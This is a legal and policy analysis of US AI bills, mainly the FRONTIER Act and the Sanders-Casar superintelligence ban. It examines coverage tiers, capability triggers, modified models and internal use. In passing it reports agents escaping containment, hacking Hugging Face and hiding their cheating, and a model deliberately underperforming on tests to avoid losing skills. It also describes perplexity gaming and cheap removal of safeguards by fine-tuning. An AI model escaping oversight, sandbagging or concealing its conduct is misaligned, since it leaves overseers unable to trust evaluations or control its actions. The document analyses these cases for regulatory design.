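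A laboratory with no sales could still spend $5 billion and stay in the lowest tier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", but the text requires a developer to meet both the spending test and the revenue test. The revenue test therefore exempts only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI while earning less than $50 million, and the spending test was supposed to reach those developers. A sponsor might want to protect noncommercial research, but an organization with $1 billion to spend on AI can afford a safety framework and an annual audit. Deleting the revenue test from the large tier would close the gap.

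The case for a revenue test is a little better at the top tier, because the test delays the cost of an IVO until a company has substantial income. But it would also exempt a company that had spent $30 billion and earned $4 billion, even though the cost of an assessor would be small for that company.

The bill does not define "gross revenues", and the omission matters most to companies with no sales. A laboratory holding $3 billion at 4 percent interest earns $120 million a year and would pass $50 million in five months. Federal tax rules generally count interest in a business's gross receipts, while ordinary companies usually report it separately from revenue. The regulator's choice between these practices could determine whether the laboratory has to write a safety framework.

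### Testing the definitions on particular companies

The spending test is most useful for a conglomerate that does little AI work. Suppose a retail group with $200 billion in annual sales spends $200 million to train one model above the compute line. California's revenue test makes it a large developer because of its retail sales. Under the FRONTIER Act, it stays in the lowest tier unless its AI spending reaches $1 billion over three years. However, the bill counts all AI spending, and its broad definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions and recommendations. If the group also spends $300 million a year on demand forecasting and fraud detection, its three-year total is $1.1 billion and it becomes a large frontier developer. Counting only spending on foundation models would avoid this.

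The act treats nonprofits like any other entity, since its definitions do not mention profit. But nonprofits normally report donations as revenue, whereas companies do not report money from selling their shares as revenue. A nonprofit that raised $2 billion in gifts and spent it on frontier models would probably be a large developer, while a startup that raised the same sum from investors and did the same work would not be, if it had no other income.

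**A foreign laboratory** falls under the bill if it operates in "interstate or foreign commerce", which in a federal statute means commerce that crosses state lines or links the United States with other countries. A Chinese company that offers its model to Americans would meet that condition. Its tier is harder to determine, because the bill counts only development spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". The company could argue that American chips and cloud services count but that salaries paid in Hangzhou do not. On that reading, it might spend $5 billion and never reach the large tier. Drafters could remove these words from the spending definition, because the definition of a frontier developer already requires a connection to US commerce.

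**A startup that releases open weights** can be small even though its model poses a large risk. Training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million at the chip prices used earlier, so the startup would need about six such runs to reach $1 billion in spending. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, so the startup must publish a transparency report by then. It does not need a framework or an audit, even though it cannot recall the weights once others have copied them. However, heavier duties might stop small companies from releasing open models at all, which would also deprive outside researchers of them. Congress could address both concerns by requiring a risk assessment before any developer releases a frontier model's weights and requiring audits only for the upper tiers.

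### Affiliates and cross-references

The bill adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, so that a group cannot stay in a lower tier by dividing its business among several companies. But the U.S. House of Representatives text raises a problem with subsidiaries because its definition of an affiliate omits direct control. The definition covers only an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled by another entity in that way, or is under common control with it in that way.

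Suppose a technology company directly owns an AI laboratory. The laboratory spends $12 billion in three years and has no revenue, because the parent sells access to its models and takes in $50 billion. Under a literal reading of the bill, the two companies are not affiliates, and the laboratory stays in the lowest tier. If the parent placed an empty holding company between them, they would become affiliates and the laboratory would be a very large frontier developer. Congress has no obvious reason to want an empty holding company to change the laboratory's tier.

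The drafters probably left out a word by mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission's standard definition covers a person who controls another "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control. A court might correct the omission, reasoning that a law covering indirect owners must also be meant to cover direct ones. But the Supreme Court generally follows a statute's own definition even when that definition differs from a word's ordinary meaning. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), it refused to supply words that Congress had apparently dropped from the bankruptcy code by mistake, and left the correction to Congress. A laboratory contesting its tier would have a serious argument, and the outcome would be uncertain. The defect matters less for emergency orders, which also bind anyone who knows of the order and acts with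 the developer to breach it.

Courts would probably have less trouble with the bill's lettered cross-references to numbered definitions, such as "subsection (l)" for the twelfth. Sections 2 and 3 use six different letters this way, and each letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of the definition that seems intended, which suggests that an earlier draft had lettered definitions. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the Supreme Court disregarded misplaced quotation marks because the rest of the statute made the intended meaning clear, and the case for correcting these cross-references is about as strong. A court could even ignore the faulty reference in the definition of a frontier developer, since the term "frontier model" already contains the compute threshold.

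The bill appears to contain two other cross-reference errors. It requires the Under Secretary, when changing a threshold, to consider the effect on companies subject to "sections 5 and 6", but section 6 only makes the duties cumulative. The drafters probably meant sections 4 and 5. The other error is in section 5's list of subsections whose violation brings a civil penalty. The list includes (k), which lets state attorneys general ask for reports but imposes no duty on developers, and omits (l), which requires very large developers to keep assessment records for five years. The drafters may have meant (l), but courts are reluctant to extend a penalty beyond its words. Under the list as written, a developer that destroyed its records could face an injunction but no fine.

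All of these errors are in the text that Trahan's office posted, which is stamped July 22, 2026, the day before the bill was introduced. BillTrack50 (2026) dates the official print on Congress.gov to August 5, so there was time to correct them first. Each can be fixed with a few words, and the affiliate definition is the most urgent because it can change a company's tier.

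## Covering systems by what they can do

Training compute and company spending are stand-ins for what a model can do, and both can miss a cheap but capable model such as DeepSeek's R1. Congress could instead write a capability-based trigger into the coverage clause, so that the law applies to any system with a specified ability, however its developer built it.

A trigger based on what a system can do can take three forms. The statute can set a general level of ability, such as outperforming people at most mental work. It can list particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into secure networks. Or it can authorize an official to test systems and designate those that meet certain criteria. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced in September 2026, combines a general level with a list. The European Union's AI Act allows for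 designation.

### A general level of ability

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The definition covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many kinds of work, in a summary released on September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That wording would cover a system that only equals a competent office worker at writing, arithmetic and planning. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human ability, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

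Comparing a system with "human" performance still leaves open which humans count. The model behind a current coding agent, which can write and correct software for hours with little supervision, can also translate, answer medical questions and solve hard mathematical problems. It outperforms the average adult at many on-screen tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that it is already superintelligent. If the comparison is with the leading specialist in each field, the answer depends on how a court divides human work into tasks and how many of them it counts. A drafter could reduce this uncertainty by specifying a comparison group, such as experienced professionals, and a published list of occupations.

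The definition rightly excludes even the best chess engines, which beat every human player but only at chess. It also excludes Evo 2, a DNA model that works with genetic sequences in ways no person can but lacks a broad range of abilities and cannot plan. This exclusion is harder to accept. If someone built a successor that was very good at designing pathogens, a test of general ability would still miss it.

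A law can also define a general level of capability for a more modest purpose than deciding which systems it covers. Sen. Josh Hawley's bill to set up an Energy Department evaluation program, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines superintelligence too. According to the summary on the legislative site Congress Docket, the definition includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, which would exclude a highly capable system that needs constant direction. But the bill uses the 10^26 threshold to decide which systems are "advanced". Developers therefore don't need the superintelligence definition to work out whether the law applies, so its uncertainty matters less.

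### Listed dangerous abilities

The Sanders-Casar bill uses a list of traits to partly fill the gap left by its general definition. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including deploying it internally.

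The coding agent almost certainly has the first trait, because AI developers use such agents to write training code and run experiments. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

An ordinary chess engine has none of the traits, but other game programs are harder to classify. Pluribus, a 2019 program that beat professional poker players, won partly by bluffing, which deceives humans in the ordinary sense of the word, yet Congress has no reason to ban it. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by listing deception as a critical safety incident only when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The same qualification would work here.

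Whether the law should cover a biology model depends on its "uplift", which normally means help beyond what a person could get elsewhere. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, so the released model probably gives little help with making a weapon. A later version trained on those viruses might help an experienced virologist but be useless to a novice. The statute should specify whose work a model must improve, and by how much, to be covered, because the ability to predict how a virus will change is also useful for designing vaccines.

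Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the ban would cover what the frontier laboratories offer now. It also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, only once and doesn't define it. This matters because Casar has cited the bill as a model for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

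A defender could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, from choosing a question to training the next model, and that a coding agent working under a researcher's direction does only part of that work. Courts give more weight to a statute's words than to its sponsors' press releases, so this reading could succeed. But "greatly accelerate" is an alternative to "automate", and an agent that doubles the pace of research seems to meet that test even if people still direct the work.

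The sponsors answer in part that the bill is narrower than critics suggest. Casar told reporters in September that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which by Stan's account applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and lasts until a new department has staff and rules. But this does not answer Reason's objection to the separate, permanent ban on precursor traits.

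In the rest of their answer, the sponsors accept that the bill would reach current models and defend that result. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar called for an immediate ban on "AI systems too powerful to control" and argued that such systems already exist. The sponsors' main example was an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders' office adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

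The incident is good evidence that some current models are dangerous, and anyone persuaded by it may see covering existing AI as the purpose of the bill. But this defense conflicts with the rest of the bill, which would let developers of advanced AI apply to the department for charters after the pause. If most models above 10^25 operations have at least one precursor trait, the permanent ban would leave the department few models to charter. The agency might avoid this problem because, according to the September 3 summary, it would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". That might work for knowledge of nerve agents, but a developer could hardly remove a coding agent's ability to speed up AI research, because AI research consists largely of writing code.

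Some supporters of strong regulation also think the proposal goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called for a federal AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed the September 3 version because its ban would be permanent and unilateral.

### Perplexity as a measure of general ability

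A number would be easier to enforce than a comparison with "human cognitive performance", and OpenAI has suggested one. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

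Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A tester runs the model through a passage and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the passage has N tokens and those probabilities are p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

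Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

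Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, because a model that learns more from each operation predicts text better. Developers can also estimate a model's perplexity roughly before a large training run. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters.

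Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He gave Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. For example, DeepSeek's R1 is V3 with further training, mostly reinforcement learning, and there is little reason to expect it to predict ordinary text much better. Yet DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 39.2 percent for V3. Perplexity also doesn't reflect the tools a model can use or how long it works on a problem.

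Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A minimum perplexity would give developers a reason to make their models look worse. A developer could train the model in the example above to give half its probability, at every step, to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Each of the four probabilities would halve, and the perplexity would rise from 4 to 8. The developer could then have its software ignore that token when the model writes, so the model's answers would be exactly as good as before. A regulator could forbid this trick, but it would have to keep detecting subtler ones.

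Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, since it can make a model more useful without improving its prediction of text. That would be a bad side effect for a safety law, because reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit flaws in how their work is scored. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the DeepSeek results and the arithmetic above independently support his first two objections.

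A statute would have to settle further details that companies could leave unspecified in a voluntary agreement. One is token size, because perplexity is calculated per token. If a second model divides the same passage into two long tokens instead of four short ones and gives the whole passage the same probability, 1/256, its perplexity is 16 instead of 4, although it predicted the text equally well. Measuring prediction per character would remove this difference. Congress would also have to say who chooses the passages and keeps them secret, because a model trained on the test text will predict it too well.

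Perplexity is harder to use for measuring how far a model exceeds people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues, found that people did worse at predicting the next token than even a fairly small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that no one would call superintelligent. Human performance therefore gives no useful starting point for a legal limit, which would have to rest on experience with particular models.

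Perplexity could still help as a second filter alongside training compute, with models that pass either threshold getting closer testing. That would catch some efficient models that a compute threshold misses. But a law that defined covered systems by perplexity alone would leave out Evo 2, which predicts DNA, and would miss much of reasoning models' progress.

### Testing to find out whether the law applies

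Suppose a statute requires safety testing for any model that can give reliable, unpublished help with making a nerve agent. A developer that has just trained a model does not know whether the model can do this. Finding out takes chemists, weeks of work and possibly classified information, so the developer has to do the required testing to learn whether the law requires it. A developer that skips the testing never learns that the law covers its model, while a more careful competitor takes on new duties because it tested.

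A ban makes this circularity worse. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a developer whose tests find a precursor trait halfway through training already possesses a prohibited system, and the test results are evidence of that. The bill limits the advantage of not testing, since Reason notes that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations, and recklessness in criminal law generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A frontier laboratory could hardly deny knowing that its next model might speed up AI research, though a smaller company might not know. Congress could remove the incentive to avoid testing by protecting any developer that tests at set intervals, reports what it finds and suspends the training run.

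The tests also go out of date. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was released in November 2023, when GPT-4 answered about 39 percent correctly. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 had scored about 78 percent on the hardest part of the set, higher than the experts it had recruited for comparison. If Congress had written "performs at expert level on GPQA" into a statute in 2023, the clause would have covered no models at first and most of the leading ones soon afterwards. A statute should therefore describe the ability and leave the choice of test to the agency, which can replace a test faster than Congress can amend a law.

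A model may also do worse in a test than in use. Sometimes the testers have not found the right instructions or tools, so a poor result shows only that they failed to get the model to do the task. Sometimes the model underperforms in response to what it reads about the test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave models arithmetic problems along with documents about how the results would be used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 99 percent when a high score had good consequences, but 34 percent when the documents indicated that a high score would lead the developer to remove the model's arithmetic skills. The researchers constructed the scenario, so the result does not show how often models do this in ordinary use. But a capability trigger would create a similar situation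 in practice, since a high score would bring restrictions on the model.

The law must also give fair notice. Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough that people can comply and officials cannot enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and guess how risky it was. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence would require a similar guess about a technology that no one has built. The Court saw no problem with laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. The six listed traits are therefore easier to defend, since a court can examine what a system does. If they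 are only examples, the "could lead to" test still applies, but the drafters could avoid the problem by making the list complete.

### Using compute to decide which models to test

Most of these problems become manageable if Congress uses two triggers in sequence. Training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance, would determine which models it must test. The abilities found in testing would then determine whether heavier duties apply. Developers would therefore know whether the law requires them to test a model before they have any results. Compute would remain a first filter, which is the use that Heim and Koessler defend.

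European chemicals law already works roughly this way. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more data. If the substance turns out to be hazardous, the authorities can restrict it or require permission for its use. Quantity is a clear basis for requiring companies to find out whether a substance is dangerous, although it does not show danger by itself.

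The EU's AI Act combines compute and ability differently. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that one will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

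An annex to the act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the computing power used and the types of input and output. They also include results on benchmarks, the model's autonomy, how easily it learns new tasks and what tools it can use. The last two criteria, which concern reach, are the number of registered users and the model's impact on the European market, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

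These criteria would let the Commission designate a model like R1 despite its modest compute. They are less useful for a biology model, because the act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. The criteria also include user counts, which are weak evidence of whether a model can help build a weapon, though a widely used chatbot may deserve attention for other reasons. A US statute aimed at catastrophic harm could drop the user counts and name dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons and hacking autonomously.

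Designation also gives developers clearer notice. If duties and penalties start only when an official notifies the developer, no one has to guess whether the law covers a model. Published criteria and a right to challenge the decision would make the power less arbitrary than the Trump administration's current reviews, whose criteria are unpublished. The Constitution may require Congress to set at least some limits of this kind. But designation can come too late, because a developer could publish a model's weights before anyone had designated it, and designating it afterward would not recall them.

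The sequence still depends on tests, which can miss a dangerous ability if the model holds back or the testers lack skill. Congress could limit the damage by keeping every model above the compute threshold subject to incident reporting and emergency orders, whatever its test scores. For the largest models, it could follow the European approach and presume that the dangerous abilities are present until the developer shows otherwise, so an inconclusive test would leave the heavier duties in place.

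Under such a law, the coding agent would be tested and its developer would probably take on the heavier duties, but the agent would remain legal to use. The chess engine would never reach the compute threshold. Evo 2 would fall below a general threshold of 10^25, but Congress could set a lower one for biological models, as Biden's 2023 order did. A low threshold is easier to justify when crossing it leads only to a test. However, testing whether a model can help with pathogens is expensive, and a university laboratory might need the government to do it.

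## Modified, copied and unreleased models

The coverage tests discussed so far treat a model as a fixed object with one developer. But developers keep training a model after releasing it, sell compressed versions and connect it to new tools. If the weights are public, other companies build their own versions. A statute has to specify which versions count as the same model, who is responsible for each, and when in a model's life the duties begin.

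### What counts as the same model

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives does not specify when a modified model becomes a separate model. But it defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, so copies of the model's weights are covered too. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and pruning deletes the parameters that matter least. Neither changes the computing used in the original training, so a compressed copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model.

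Merging is harder. It combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and makes two specialized versions, using another 6 × 10^24 on each. Each version totals 9.6 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer merges them, the merged model draws on 1.02 × 10^26 operations, counting the shared base once. The bill does not specify whether both specializations count toward the merged model's total.

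The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a broader view of what counts as one model. According to the copy posted by PPC Land (2025), they treat anything the original provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission chose this approach because distillation, quantization and merging make it difficult to separate one model from the next. Under this approach, the base, both versions and the merged model are one model. This is simpler, but one set of documents may have to describe several quite different products.

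Connecting a model to a web browser or running a thousand copies of it as a team of agents involves no training, so neither adds to the count of training operations. A team of five different models, each trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, contains no frontier model, regardless of what the five can do together.

The bill addresses tools through the term "substantial modification", which covers a significant change in deployment, such as a new feature, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer initially decides whether it does, and the Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to issue criteria for that decision.

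The definition has a gap for models that become more dangerous through further training. Suppose a developer retrains a released chatbot so that it becomes much better at breaking into networks, then offers it on the same website with the same features. Because the deployment has not changed, the developer must produce another transparency report only if the retrained model is "new", a word the bill does not define. Extending the definition to cover significant increases in dangerous capability would close the gap.

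### When each duty begins

A company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore give outside safety testers access without publishing a transparency report. It is less clear whether a preview for 500 paying customers counts as deployment, since the developer can say that it mainly wants their feedback.

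The bill does not define "internal use", although three of its sections depend on the idea. If a contractor's employee uses the model on the developer's own systems, that could count as internal use or as use by a third party.

| Stage | What the July bill provides |
|---|---|
| Training | Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce can suspend development by emergency order. Large developers must also have registered. |
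| Internal use | Incident reporting and emergency orders continue. Large developers must assess the model under their safety framework when deciding whether to use it, and send the Under Secretary a risk summary, normally every three months. For very large developers, the IVO's assessment also covers internal use. |
| Release | Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying the model or at the same time. |
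| Substantial modification | The developer must publish another transparency report. The Under Secretary can require a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment. |

The first row is correct only if the bill counts planned training as well as completed training. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations spread evenly over 90 days passes 10^26 on day 30. If a thief copies the weights on day 20, the company could argue that it has no incident to report because the model is not yet a frontier model. The Secretary would have difficulty suspending the run before day 30 for the same reason.

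The European guidelines avoid this problem by having providers estimate their total compute before the large run starts, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training does. The FRONTIER Act could likewise treat a model as a frontier model from the start of any run the developer expects to exceed 10^26 operations.

A developer can publish the transparency report at the same time as it releases the model. That is tolerable for a model behind a website, because the developer can withdraw access if a reader of the report spots a danger, but it is a poor rule for open weights, which can't be recalled. Under the bill, "releasing a model weight" is a substantial modification, so a developer that has sold access for a year and then publishes the weights must publish a second report, also with no waiting period. Requiring that report 30 days before the weights are published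 would give the government time to act while an order could still be effective.

### A small change to another company's model

Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it to draft contracts. The fine-tuning takes 10^22 operations, or about $14,000 of computing at the prices used earlier. Whether the startup is now a frontier developer depends on how a court reads two definitions together.

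The broad reading starts with the definition of a frontier model, which counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording doesn't require the preceding model to be the developer's own. On this reading, the contract model's total compute is therefore slightly above 1.2 × 10^26, and the startup has trained a frontier model because fine-tuning is a kind of training.

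The narrow reading starts with the definition of a frontier developer, which covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. The startup used less than a ten-thousandth of that quantity. The phrase "the developer" also suggests that one company did both the original training and the later work. The emergency-order section expressly covers modified models, but the definitions do not mention other companies' modifications. In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court said that courts generally presume that such differences between sections are deliberate.

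The narrow reading is probably better, partly because the broad one would have odd results. For example, a bank that spends $400 million a year on AI and fine-tunes the same model for its call center would become a large frontier developer, even though it added almost nothing to the model's abilities.

But the narrow reading also leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model meets the definition of a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so the model has no frontier developer to file reports or receive an emergency order.

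Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. It then has to document only its changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this test never applies to the original provider. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them.

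For the startup's model, one-third of the original compute is 4 × 10^25 operations, or about $56 million of computing. The startup and the bank are far below that. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A developer that doesn't publish its compute can therefore bring its customers under the law at one-twelfth of the threshold that would otherwise apply.

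The one-third rule would not solve the case of the two companies, because 2 × 10^25 is only 22 percent of 9 × 10^25. It also misses changes that take little compute but matter a great deal, such as the DeepSeek fine-tuning that enabled an Alibaba model to beat o1-mini on several tests. The threshold for that model would be about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, one-third of its original compute. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens and it trained on them twice, the formula gives about 3 × 10^21 operations, one four-hundredth of the threshold.

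Removing a model's safeguards can cost even less. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused. The FRONTIER Act partly covers this, since a developer that opens a new fine-tuning service for a frontier model may have made a substantial modification. It has no equivalent provision for a stranger who downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes away its safeguards.

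Congress could write separate rules for these cases. A company whose training takes a model past 10^26 operations would become its frontier developer if it contributed at least some minimum, such as 10^25 operations. A company that modifies a model already above the threshold would become one only if it added at least a third of the original compute, or if it knowingly removed safeguards and distributed the result. The distribution requirement would let researchers remove safeguards to study what happens without becoming frontier developers for doing so.

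### Distilled models and downloaded copies

Distillation produces a student model with its own weights and training history. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by another company's frontier model. The training takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations, about 1/2,000 of the threshold. The student is not a frontier model under the bill, even if it has acquired much of the teacher's knowledge of network intrusion.

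The emergency-order section is broader. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order against a frontier model also applies to models made by fine-tuning, quantizing, pruning or merging it. It also applies to any model "developed after service of the order" that someone trains "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this clause, a developer could obey an order to stop using a model while training a near-copy of it.

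This clause restricts other companies less than it seems to. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. An independent company that bought access to the teacher and built a student for its own purposes may not meet that description, even though the order nominally applies to its model. The clause does not cover a student finished even a day before the order. The Secretary could not issue a separate order against the student either, because that power covers only frontier models.

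Copying the distillation clause directly into the coverage definition would risk covering too many models. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, and a developer that collects it may not know which model wrote what. The definition would also cover a student model that learned only to translate recipes. The law could instead treat deliberate, large-scale training on a frontier model's outputs as a reason to test the student, and impose heavier duties only if it turned out to have dangerous abilities.

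Copies that the public has already downloaded are a harder problem. Suppose the Secretary orders the developer of an open-weight frontier model to stop distributing it after a hospital has downloaded a copy. A website operator who learns of the order and keeps hosting the weights for the developer is probably acting in concert with the developer. The hospital, which runs the model on its own computers, probably is not. The bill's wording resembles the federal rule on who must obey a court injunction, and courts have long read that rule to exclude outsiders who act independently of the party under the injunction. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alemite Manufacturing Corp. v. Staff* (1930) that a court cannot "enjoin the world at large".

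The Secretary also could not issue an order to the hospital directly, since it has not trained anything. If it had fine-tuned its copy on medical notes, the broad reading would make it a frontier developer, and the Secretary could issue it an order. The government's power to stop the model would then depend on a slight modification that made it no more dangerous. Congress could give the Secretary power over anyone who hosts or runs a frontier model, but the government could not find every private copy. Orders to hosting sites and cloud providers would be easier to enforce but would still leave many copies in use.

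### Models that never leave the company

A law that applied only after a model's release would miss some of the most capable models, because developers use models internally before releasing them and may never release some. An unreleased model can still write the company's code, run experiments and use the company's network. Limiting the law to released models would also give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous models for internal use.

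The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for covering models before release, since it harmed another company without involving any customer. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam (D-VA), a cosponsor, wanted to add rules on model containment because of the incident. Containment matters most while a developer is still testing a model, so such rules would do little in a law that applied only from release.

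European law covers some internal use of models. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used a model only to research its successor could argue that neither condition applied. The FRONTIER Act does not include these conditions.

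The objection to covering unreleased models is that it regulates research. Much of an AI company's work with these models is experimental, and many experiments fail. A company would have to write risk summaries about models it may soon abandon. An emergency order could also stop an experiment based on a prediction about an unfinished model, an interruption that rivals abroad would not face.

Federal law already regulates research where the laboratory itself is the source of danger. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and follow security rules, even if they sell nothing. The FRONTIER Act's routine duties are lighter in one respect, because developers don't need approval for particular experiments. The Secretary can also limit an emergency order to particular people or purposes, for instance by stopping a model from running the company's coding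 agents while letting researchers study it in isolation. The objection justifies short paperwork and narrow orders, but not an exemption for internal use.

The bill is weakest on laboratories that only do research. A developer with no revenue stays in the lowest tier and owes no risk summaries. If it never deploys a model, it owes no transparency report either. It could run a frontier model internally for years and tell the government nothing unless a critical safety incident occurred. The bill could fix this with little burden on developers by requiring a short risk summary from every frontier developer that uses a frontier model internally for more than three months.

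## Defining catastrophic harm: deaths, dollars and causes

A risk is catastrophic under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act only if it meets every element of the bill's definition. Each element excludes some harms, and some of these exclusions are unintended.

### The elements of the definition

The bill's test of scale is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and injuries are counted together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet it. The bill does not define "serious injury", so a developer can't tell whether a night in the hospital or a psychiatric breakdown counts. Congress could borrow the definition of "serious bodily injury" in federal criminal law, which covers injuries that involve a substantial risk of death, extreme pain, lasting disfigurement, or lasting loss of function.

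The harm must arise from a single incident, which excludes harms that accumulate slowly. A chatbot with several hundred million users will eventually play some part in more than 50 serious injuries, and Congress may prefer to leave those to product liability and consumer protection law.

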